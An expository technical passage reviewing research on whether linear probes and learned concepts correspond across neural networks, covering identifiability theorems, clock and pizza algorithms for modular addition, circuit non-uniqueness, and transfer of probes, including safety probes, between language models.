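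Levels often fail to match in practice. Wu and colleagues compared seven countries' results on a 1999 international mathematics test, two countries at a time. All 21 pairs passed the configural test and 19 also had matching loadings, but only 7 had matching intercepts as well. None of those 7 paired an English-speaking country with an East Asian one.

Rescaling can help. If researchers subtract each model's average score on a shared set of inputs and divide by the standard deviation, the two noiseless monitors above give identical scores. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) similarly expresses each neuron's reading relative to that neuron's spread on ordinary input, which made readings comparable across checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B that spanned two trillion training tokens. However, rescaling doesn't equalise noise. Even strict invariance can't show that a probe has found the right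 concept, since a familiarity score could pass the same tests.

### Five ways to correspond

Score distributions reveal nothing about where a variable sits in a model or when it develops. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which parts of two models might correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at similar points in training.
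- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other parts in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy corresponding regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers the functional axis the only strictly necessary one, but argues that agreement on the others strengthens the case for calling two mechanisms the same. Mechanisms can also agree on some axes and differ on others, as Trott found when looking for "1-back" attention heads, which direct attention from each token to the one just before it. Trott used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. At 16 checkpoints, Trott ran natural English stories through every model and measured each head's attention to the preceding token.

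Strong 1-back attention appeared at a very consistent time, around training step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. The curves of 1-back attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, though larger models developed it slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across sizes there was only some tendency towards the middle layers.

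The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same step will correlate strongly. Each curve also tracks the highest value among all of a model's heads, so it shows when some head reached a given level, not how one particular head developed. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, which is the only strictly necessary axis.

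Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, added a functional test. They studied attention heads that link an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Disabling these heads made the models worse at distinguishing the meanings, particularly the 14-million-parameter model. In that model, the heads' attention often changed with the position and part of speech of the word that settles the meaning, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were robust to such changes. Heads in two models can therefore meet the same functional definition on one set of sentences and differ on another.

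### Comparing algorithms without knowing them

Researchers would normally compare causal roles directly by working out what each model does and then comparing the descriptions. Sun and Toneva try to avoid the first step. They define an interpretation as a human-readable account of how a model performs a task, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

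Their test, called Congruity, works as follows:

1. Make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect how it performs the task. Each variant should still have the original's interpretation.
2. Run the same inputs through the variants and record their activations.
3. Take a variant of the first model and check whether it is closer to another variant of the first model or to a variant of the second. The distance depends on how well linear maps can reconstruct each set of activations from the other.
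4. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

Let s be the number of comparisons, out of 2n, in which the variant from the same model was at least as close. The result is:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models share an interpretation, it should not matter which model a variant came from, so variants of the same model should be closer in about half of the comparisons. With n = 10, there are 20 comparisons, and congruity is 0.9 if variants of the same model are closer in 11 of them (s = 11) and 0.1 if they are closer in 19.

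Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. It therefore showed how similar two algorithms were, as well as whether they matched exactly.

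They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

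This is good evidence that the test can detect known differences, but making the variants requires knowing which components matter for the task. For these sentences, Sun and Toneva took that information from the earlier circuit studies. If the variants differ too little from their original, the test may also classify models that share an algorithm as different. The test compares how models perform a whole task, so it can't identify which direction in one model corresponds to a probe's direction in another.

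Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds that relate the similarity of activations to the similarity of interpretations. The upper bound loosens as the networks that fit an interpretation become more varied. An interpretation can be as specific as the full circuit, which only that circuit fits, or as broad as "gives the right answers", which every successful network fits and which makes similar activations uninformative. Whether two models share an algorithm therefore depends on how abstractly we describe the algorithm.

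### Clocks, pizzas and modular addition

Modular addition shows how much the level of description matters. It works like arithmetic on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer learned this task by placing numbers on a circle and adding their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and argues that some networks use a different one.

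They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Both kinds of network turned a number a into a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. They did the same for the second number, b. In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates to obtain the point at the summed angle:

(cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b))

In the pizza algorithm, it averages the two points instead. The midpoint is:

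cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and this line defines a pair of opposite "pizza slices". The MLP then doubles the line's angle to recover the sum. The table shows this for a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees.

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Midpoint | Angle after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
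| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0°, 30° | 0.97 from the centre, at 15° | 30° |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300°, 90° | 0.26 from the centre, at 15° | 30° |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180°, 210° | 0.97 from the centre, at 195° | 390°, the same as 30° |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30°, 210° | at the centre | none |

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because every such pair has the same midpoint, the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w. One network that Zhong and colleagues classed as using the pizza algorithm got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

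The two algorithms also score answers differently. The clock gives a candidate answer c a score of cos w(a+b−c). The pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so its score also depends on how far apart a and b are. For individual circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also compared how sensitive the output was to each input. These sensitivities should be symmetric in a pizza but not in a clock. Their similarity was 99.4% in the pizza network and 33.4% in the clock network.

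A refitted probe for the first number's position on the circle would succeed on the embeddings of both networks, and a rotation might align the circles. On this account, however, the networks would use the same variable in different ways. At the next stage, a probe for the sum could read cos w(a+b) directly from the clock's summed point, but no weighted sum of the midpoint's coordinates correlates with cos w(a+b) across all pairs of numbers. In the network that uses the midpoint, the probe would work only after the MLP had doubled the angle.

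Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this contrast. They took a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the MLP's neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the group they plotted, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that supposedly characterises a pizza network. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, another supposed sign of a pizza network. They found the same patterns in hundreds of newly trained networks, with nearly identical results for the two architectures.

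They explain this with a model in which each neuron's input is the sum of two waves:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If the shifts φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group of neurons depends only on the two coordinates of the midpoint, which gives a disc. If the shifts vary independently, it depends on all four coordinates of the two original points, which gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Networks that received a and b side by side, rather than added or averaged, learned the torus.

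A linear alignment map can turn the torus into the disc, up to scale, by adding the matching coordinates of the two points, but no linear map can turn the disc back into the torus. A linear probe for cos wa would be perfect on the torus but could explain only half the variance on the disc, because cos wa appears there only in a sum with cos wb. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as one family and conclude that all these networks support the idea of universal representations. Someone who required linear maps in both directions would count the two as different.

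The shared disc is strong evidence against a sharp divide between clocks and pizzas at that layer. But the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared still differed in how symmetrically their outputs responded to the two inputs.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued for a single algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, neurons of each frequency respond to a set of roughly equivalent answers, and combining several frequencies singles out the correct one. Clocks and pizzas both fit this description, much as two programs can carry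 out the same search with different data structures. Two models may therefore use the same algorithm at this abstract level even if their internal operations differ.

Models can also seem to differ because of how researchers order the inputs. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use every frequency, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this to the order of the inputs rather than to a different algorithm. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, multiplication becomes addition around a circle.

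## When theory says a readable concept must recur

Two models with identical outputs can have very different activations, but theorems limit the difference at the last layer. If the outputs match exactly and the model meets a condition on its output vectors, one model's activations are a linear transformation of the other's, so every linear probe on one has an exact counterpart on the other. The guarantee weakens when the outputs match only approximately, and it doesn't extend to the middle layers, where researchers fit many probes.

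### From equal outputs to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic result for models that assign the next token y after a context x the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z))

where the sum runs over all tokens z. Here f(x) is the activation that feeds the output, and g(y) is a fixed vector for token y. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, as do many image classifiers, with class labels in place of tokens.

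Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′, gives every token the same probability as the first model does after every context. Let d be the number of entries in each activation. The proof has four steps.

1. Divide the probability of token a by that of token b. The sums cancel, and taking the logarithm leaves f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
2. The second model gives the same ratio, so f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).
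3. Choose d pairs of tokens. Put the first model's difference vectors in the columns of a matrix L and the second model's in L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L and L′ have inverses, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The matrix A doesn't depend on x, so one matrix works for every context. Step 4 requires the model to have d token differences, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. This is the diversity condition, and it takes at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has more than enough tokens, with about 50,000 of them and activations with roughly a thousand entries.

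Since f(x) = A⁻¹f′(x), a probe with weights w on the first model gives the same scores on the second if it keeps its bias and its weights become

w′ = A⁻ᵀw

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A.

For example, two models might each have three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and activations with two entries. In the first model, subtracting the vector for "maybe" from the vectors for "yes" and "no" gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, it gives (1, −1) and (0, 1). Step 4 gives a matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which turns (x, y) into (x + y, y). The activation (2, 1) for "Paris is in France" becomes (3, 1). In both models, the log-odds are 2 for "yes" against "maybe" and 1 for "no" against "maybe".

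The earlier truth probe had weights (2, −1) and bias −1. A⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the new weights are (2, −3). The new probe gives "Paris is in France" a score of 2×3 − 3×1 − 1 = 2, as before. "Paris is in Japan" moves from (1, 3) to (4, 3) and still scores −2. With the new coordinates, the old weights would give both sentences a score of 4.

### What the map preserves

An invertible linear map preserves linear decodability, because each probe on the original representation has a counterpart on the mapped one with identical scores, and therefore the same accuracy and AUROC. Researchers often penalise large weights when they fit a probe, and the match may then be inexact because the map can change the length of the weight vector.

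The map also preserves parallel differences. If moving from "easy" to "easiest" shifts the activation in the same direction as moving from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it also does in the other. But the map can change lengths, angles and cosine similarities, and perpendicular directions may not stay perpendicular. In the example, A sends the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The cosine similarity between the two sentences about Paris rises from 0.71 to 0.95. So if the directions for truth and harmfulness are perpendicular in one model, the theorem gives no reason to expect this in another, even one with identical outputs.

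The theorem applies to every linearly readable property, including ones the probe was not meant to detect. If a sentence's familiarity is readable in one model, it is readable in the other too. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, where training runs agree with one another, from structural identifiability, where they also agree with the real factors behind the data. Roeder and colleagues' theorem establishes only statistical identifiability, so it supports the premise that a variable recurs but not the premise that the variable is the named concept.

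### All or none

The diversity condition matters because a model that fails it can hold information that doesn't affect its output. Suppose activations have three entries, but all token vectors have the same third entry. One model could use the third activation entry to store whether a sentence is true, while another stores noise there, and their outputs could still be identical. A probe for truth might then succeed on only one of them.

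*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and the requirement that activations have the same number of entries. It proves that two models have the same output distribution exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the output. The remaining parts can differ in any way. The part that affects the output must have the same number of dimensions in both models, even if one has longer activations. The paper calls this number the model's effective complexity.

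Their all-or-none theorem concerns what happens when a query q follows a context s. For instance, s might be "All roads lead to Rome" and q "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the query linearly if there are a fixed matrix Q and a fixed vector r such that, for every context,

f(s, q) = Qf(s) + r

This has to hold only in the directions that matter for the possible answers. A linear probe on f(s), computed before the question appears, can then reproduce the probabilities the model would give "yes" and "no" after the question.

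With the diversity condition, applying A to both sides gives f′(s, q) = AQA⁻¹f′(s) + Ar, which proves that the second model also represents the query linearly, with a different matrix and vector. Without the condition, the theorem requires the directions involved to lie in the part of the representation that affects the output. If they do, either every model with a given output distribution has the property or none does. The result covers linear probing in this sense, as well as subspaces that encode the answer to a query. Parallel vectors are guaranteed to stay parallel only within the part that affects the output.

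The probing property here applies only to probes that predict the model's own answers, not labels supplied by people. If a model gives wrong answers to "Is this statement true?", a probe that reproduces them perfectly is a poor truth probe. A probe for human labels is sure to have a counterpart if its weights lie entirely in the part of the representation that affects the output.

The theorem also doesn't explain why linear properties exist, since it holds equally well if none of the equivalent models has the property. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often see parallel vectors in plots of whole representations, where the theorem doesn't guarantee them. They suggest that the models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why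 a linear property turns up in many models.

### When outputs are close but not equal

Real training runs don't produce exactly equal distributions. Marconato and colleagues note that models have limited capacity, and that a model of this form gives every string some probability even though many strings never occur in real text. Their analysis also requires both models to have the same tokens, but models from different developers often have different ones.

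Nelson and colleagues measured the last-layer alignment of two Pythia-160M models trained with different seeds. After the best linear map, the average error was 13.1% of the diameter of the representation space, which they call excellent alignment. But reordering the entries and flipping their signs was enough to bring the error down to 21.9%, so the best linear map removed only about 40% of the remaining error.

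The usual measure of closeness between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Standard training minimises it, up to a constant. The central theorem of *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) is that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map brings their representations close together.

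The reason is that KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens, while the proof of linear identifiability relies on them. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.005, but the log-odds between the second and third tokens change from 2.9 to −2.9. Step 2 of the proof requires these log-odds to match.

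Nielsen and colleagues built such models by placing inputs in clusters, each near the vector for its label, then rearranging the clusters and labels together in the second model. Longer label vectors make both models more confident, so the probabilities of the other labels matter less. Increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, stayed at or below 0.001.

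They saw a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one model, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships. In another, it lay between automobiles and horses. The models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55, so nearly equal loss doesn't guarantee similar representations. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, however, so their distributions were not nearly equal. The researchers had also restricted the representations to two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten clusters and gives each only a few neighbours.

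### Distances that do give a guarantee

Under a stricter measure of closeness, models with close output distributions do have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues' log-likelihood variance distance rescales two models' log-probabilities and measures how much the gap between them varies across inputs and labels, counting unlikely labels as much as likely ones. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2dε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity.

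That guarantee is far too weak for current models. With two dimensions, it is informative only if ε is below 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. With 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.0001. The measure was still useful in experiments where the guarantee was uninformative. The researchers trained networks on an artificial classification task, with hidden layers from 16 to 256 units wide and 20 seeds for each width. Wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations, and varied less between seeds.

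A simpler distance appears in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026). A logit is the score f(x)·g(y) before the model converts it into a probability. The squared logit distance D² adds up the squared differences between two models' logits over all tokens and averages the total over contexts, after centring each model's logits on zero. The paper proves a bound that applies directly to probes. If a linear probe recovers a concept's probabilities exactly in one model, then the best refitted probe on the other has an error, measured in KL divergence, of at most

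½ × c² × D²

where c reflects how large a combination of token vectors it takes to build the first probe's weights. A concept that lies along directions with little influence on the logits has a large c, and so a weak guarantee.

A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if neither model gives any token a probability below some minimum τ. Under that condition, D² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees, at best, that D² is below about 23,000.

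The paper also tests whether concepts survive distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teachers were trained to classify bird images into 33 classes and to make 33 attributes, such as crest colour, linearly readable. The students were trained only on the teachers' outputs for the bird classes.

| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of attribute probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
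|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would give 3% on the attributes, so the first student lost almost all the linear information about them while classifying birds slightly better than its teacher. Here a successful probe had no useful counterpart in a model that does the same job. But the students trained on logits also ended up closer to their teachers in KL divergence, so the result doesn't show that the concept vanished despite a small KL divergence. The representations had only ten dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also note that other researchers have found linear similarity between models trained in the standard way, which suggests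 that something besides closeness in KL divergence produces it.

### Earlier layers

Two models can have identical outputs without a linear map between their middle layers, because later layers can undo a nonlinear change. In the Othello example, a disc's colour was p × m, where p is the current player and m is whether the disc belongs to that player, each coded as 1 or −1. Suppose one model's middle layer stores p and m, while another's stores p and the colour. The second model's later layers can multiply p by the colour to recover m, then do everything the first model does. The two models' outputs agree in every game, but a linear probe for "mine" works only in the first model's middle layer.

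Nelson and colleagues proved a result for middle layers by assuming there are no large distortions of this kind. Suppose two models have the same outputs, and their later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then their middle-layer activations match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This is stronger than the last-layer result because rotations preserve angles.

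The paper acknowledges that the condition is hard to test, but argues that many common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. However, when two different contexts call for the same next token, a language model can discard the difference between them, so it may bring them closer together instead of preserving the distance. The theorem is therefore least likely to apply to a probe for a property that matters little to the next token.

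### Several explanations of one network

Even a single network may fit more than one account of which variables it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough that almost every possible explanation could be checked. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

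They searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons. On average, 536 assignments per circuit were consistent with the activations.

One neuron can fit several gates. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5, so probes for both gates would be perfect.

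Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that acted as its intermediate variables. They tested candidates with interchange interventions, checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with a perfect score, with both algorithms represented. So when a variable passes a causal test, that doesn't show that its algorithm is the only one that fits.

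As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These counts partly reflect what the researchers treat as different, since two circuits count separately even if they differ only in a connection that never changes an answer. However, preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough, or adopting stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states.

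Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of it, in which two circuits each retain nearly all of the model's performance on a task but share few connections.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question about *The Lion King* had the answer "Scar" and required "Simba" as an intermediate step. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", which made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where the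 full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower and a smaller change was enough to switch it.

Two such subsets could belong to the same mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly added up, as they would if many neurons pushed the residual stream in the same direction. In that case, the direction would stay the same even though the choice of neurons was arbitrary, and a probe on the residual stream could read the same variable whichever subset had moved it. Yavuz's experiments don't test this possibility.

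## Testing one model's probe on another model

Researchers can test whether a probe from one real language model works on another, which the theorems don't guarantee. They freeze a probe fitted on one model, express a second model's activations in matching coordinates, and check whether the probe still separates the classes.

### Why the alignment can't use concept labels

A refitted probe is trained on new labels, so it can use anything that separates the classes in the second model, even if the first probe used something else. A frozen probe can't adjust, so it succeeds only if the second model's activations vary with the labels in a way that matches the first model's.

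This advantage disappears if researchers use concept labels to fit the alignment map. Suppose a matrix M carries the second model's activation h into the first model's space, where the probe has weights w. The score is then

w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h

so the transferred probe is just a linear probe on the second model with weights Mᵀw. By choosing M with the help of labels, researchers could give Mᵀw any direction, including the one a refitted probe would find. A map fitted on unlabelled text settles Mᵀw before anyone looks at a label.

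*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* transferred a sentiment probe from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one using only 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained on the larger model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had more mixed results when it transferred probes that read a few sparse autoencoder features from the 70-million to the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. These probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on those about code and language. Refitting them restored their performance, so a study that only refitted probes would have missed the poor transfer on those datasets.

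### Distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each input by how far it lies from a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

1. Take 300 or 600 anchors from the task's training data and run them through every model.
2. For each input and anchor, join the activations from all layers into one long vector. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation gives 131,072 numbers.
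3. Measure the angle between the input's vector u and each anchor's vector v, which is arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)).
4. Fit a linear probe to these angles in one model, using labelled examples.
5. Freeze the probe and apply it to the angles from another model.

Every model produces the same number of angles in the same order, whatever its width or depth. Rotating the activations doesn't change the angles. In the earlier example, the rotation moved "Paris is in France" from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). It would also move an anchor at (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the angle between the sentence and the anchor would be about 27 degrees in both models.

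The invertible linear maps in the identifiability theorems can change angles, so the theorems don't imply that this method will work. When it does work, the models match more closely than the theorems require, at least in the angles the probe relies on.

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether the shared coordinates were necessary. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so a probe trained on one model's raw activations can be applied directly to the other's. On multiple-choice questions, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480, about chance. Anchored probes averaged 0.940 on the same pair.

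The table shows the main results. In the last two columns, the probe comes from another model, called the source. The "selected source" is the source whose probe did best on the other source models. The selection used no labels from the target model.

| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Anchored probe, same model | Average over sources | Selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | correct option | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
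| SciQ | correct option | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA | correct option | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails | unsafe response | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | unsafe response | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | whether the solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Transfer was almost complete on MMLU and SciQ, which test general and scientific knowledge. It was much worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions often elicit common misconceptions. The MATH-500 probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution. With a selected source, they did as well as ordinary probes trained on the target model (0.780 against 0.779).

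These AUROCs don't show that the old threshold would still work. The losses from transfer were also larger at a fixed false-alarm rate than in AUROC. When 10% of safe BeaverTails responses raised an alarm, same-model probes caught 82.0% of unsafe responses, while probes transferred from a selected source model caught 63.5%.

For the two safety datasets, Bakker and Louizos chose prompts so that up to 40% had led another model to give an unsafe response, then used all the training prompts as anchors. Although the anchors were unlabelled, harmfulness was therefore one of the main differences among them. This makes the result weaker evidence about how the models organise text in general.

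### Failed transfer of a readable property

Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the target model worked. On TruthfulQA, every probe from another model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, with an average AUROC of 0.464, while a probe trained on that model did well. On MATH-500, transferred probes reached only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on it. On the multiple-choice questions, however, probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.944. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. This may have contributed to the failure on mathematics, but Bakker and Louizos could not separate its effect from that of other differences.

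The successful probes may have been detecting the option the model was about to choose, which is usually the correct one if the model is accurate. This could also explain the failure on TruthfulQA. Probes trained to predict the model's choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.983 to 0.999. Probes for the correct option transferred best on SciQ, where the models answered 95.8% of questions correctly, followed by MMLU (87.4%) and TruthfulQA (68.8%). Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate model on TruthfulQA, at 55.8%. Across all 36 combinations of target model and multiple-choice dataset, the rank correlation between the target model's accuracy and the AUROC of probes transferred to it was 0.976.

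Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer may be less reliable for models that do poorly on a task. But the same pattern would appear if the transferred probes mostly detected each model's choice, and if the further information about correctness that same-model probes found did not transfer. The shared variable would then be closer to the answer the model is about to give than to the true answer.

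Transfer also depended on which model the probe came from. In a separate test on MMLU, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, almost matching the larger model's own probe (0.960). The larger model's probe scored 0.505 on the smaller model, which is near chance, although the smaller model's own probe reached 0.682. Sharing a variable is symmetric, so successful transfer in one direction can't establish that two models share one.

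Transfer can also fail because the two models' probe inputs are on different scales. When Bakker and Louizos used a small nonlinear probe on BeaverTails and standardised its inputs with the first model's averages and spreads, the transferred AUROC was 0.577. Standardising the second model's inputs with that model's own anchors raised this to 0.765, still without labels. The change made little difference to linear probes.

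### Rotations fitted on neutral sentences

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, instead fitted maps between models. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset through each of six models. For each of the 30 ordered pairs, they used the orthogonal Procrustes method to find the rotation that best matched one model's activations to the other's. The rotation cannot stretch or shrink directions within the space that the sentences' activations span.

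Their best probes used the difference between the two classes' average activations as weights. On two safety datasets and a test of how hard mathematics problems are, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of the same kind of probe trained on the target model. On TruthfulQA they kept 86%, but only 74% when compared with a logistic regression probe, which did better on the target. The percentage kept therefore depends partly on how good the comparison probe is.

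A probe trained on a few labelled examples from the target model can often match one transferred without labels. This took at most 4 examples for XSTest (a dataset of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them), 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for the mathematics problems. Label-free transfer is still useful when no labels are available.

Alpman and Altun also tried the anchor method of Bakker and Louizos. Across four tasks, rotation gave a higher AUROC than the anchor method, by 0.11 with logistic regression probes and 0.19 with mean-difference probes. Some failures of anchored probes may therefore come from the anchor coordinates rather than from differences between the models.

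More flexible maps, including neural networks, fitted the neutral sentences more closely than rotations did but transferred probes between models less well, even with up to 20,000 sentences. They shrank some directions more than others, which distorted the directions the probes used.

Transfer was worse for sycophancy, where the label records whether the target model changes its answer to agree with the user. Logistic regression probes reached 0.82 on their own model and 0.62 on another. Part of the drop occurs because models change their answers on different prompts, so the correct label for a prompt can depend on the model. Over all 300 prompts, Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the loss for mean-difference probes to these label differences and 69% to the direction itself. They conclude that transfer works when labels depend on the input and degrades when they depend on the model's behaviour.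 However, probes for a model's chosen option transfer almost perfectly, even though that label also depends on behaviour.

### Carrying probes and steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, for truthfulness and sentiment.

They first compared the two kinds of direction within each model, using the family

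w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. The number λ controls how much the direction corrects for noise. In the earlier example, the activation entries were h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n. If the noise n has a variance of 1, w(λ) is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). For small λ this is close to (1, −1), the probe that cancels the noise, and for large λ it is close to (1, 0), the mean difference.

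Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per activation entry. They compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that no direction would seem more effective just because it disturbed the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes used λ between τ and 3τ and had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The strongest steering directions used λ between 10τ and 316τ and were closer to the mean difference.

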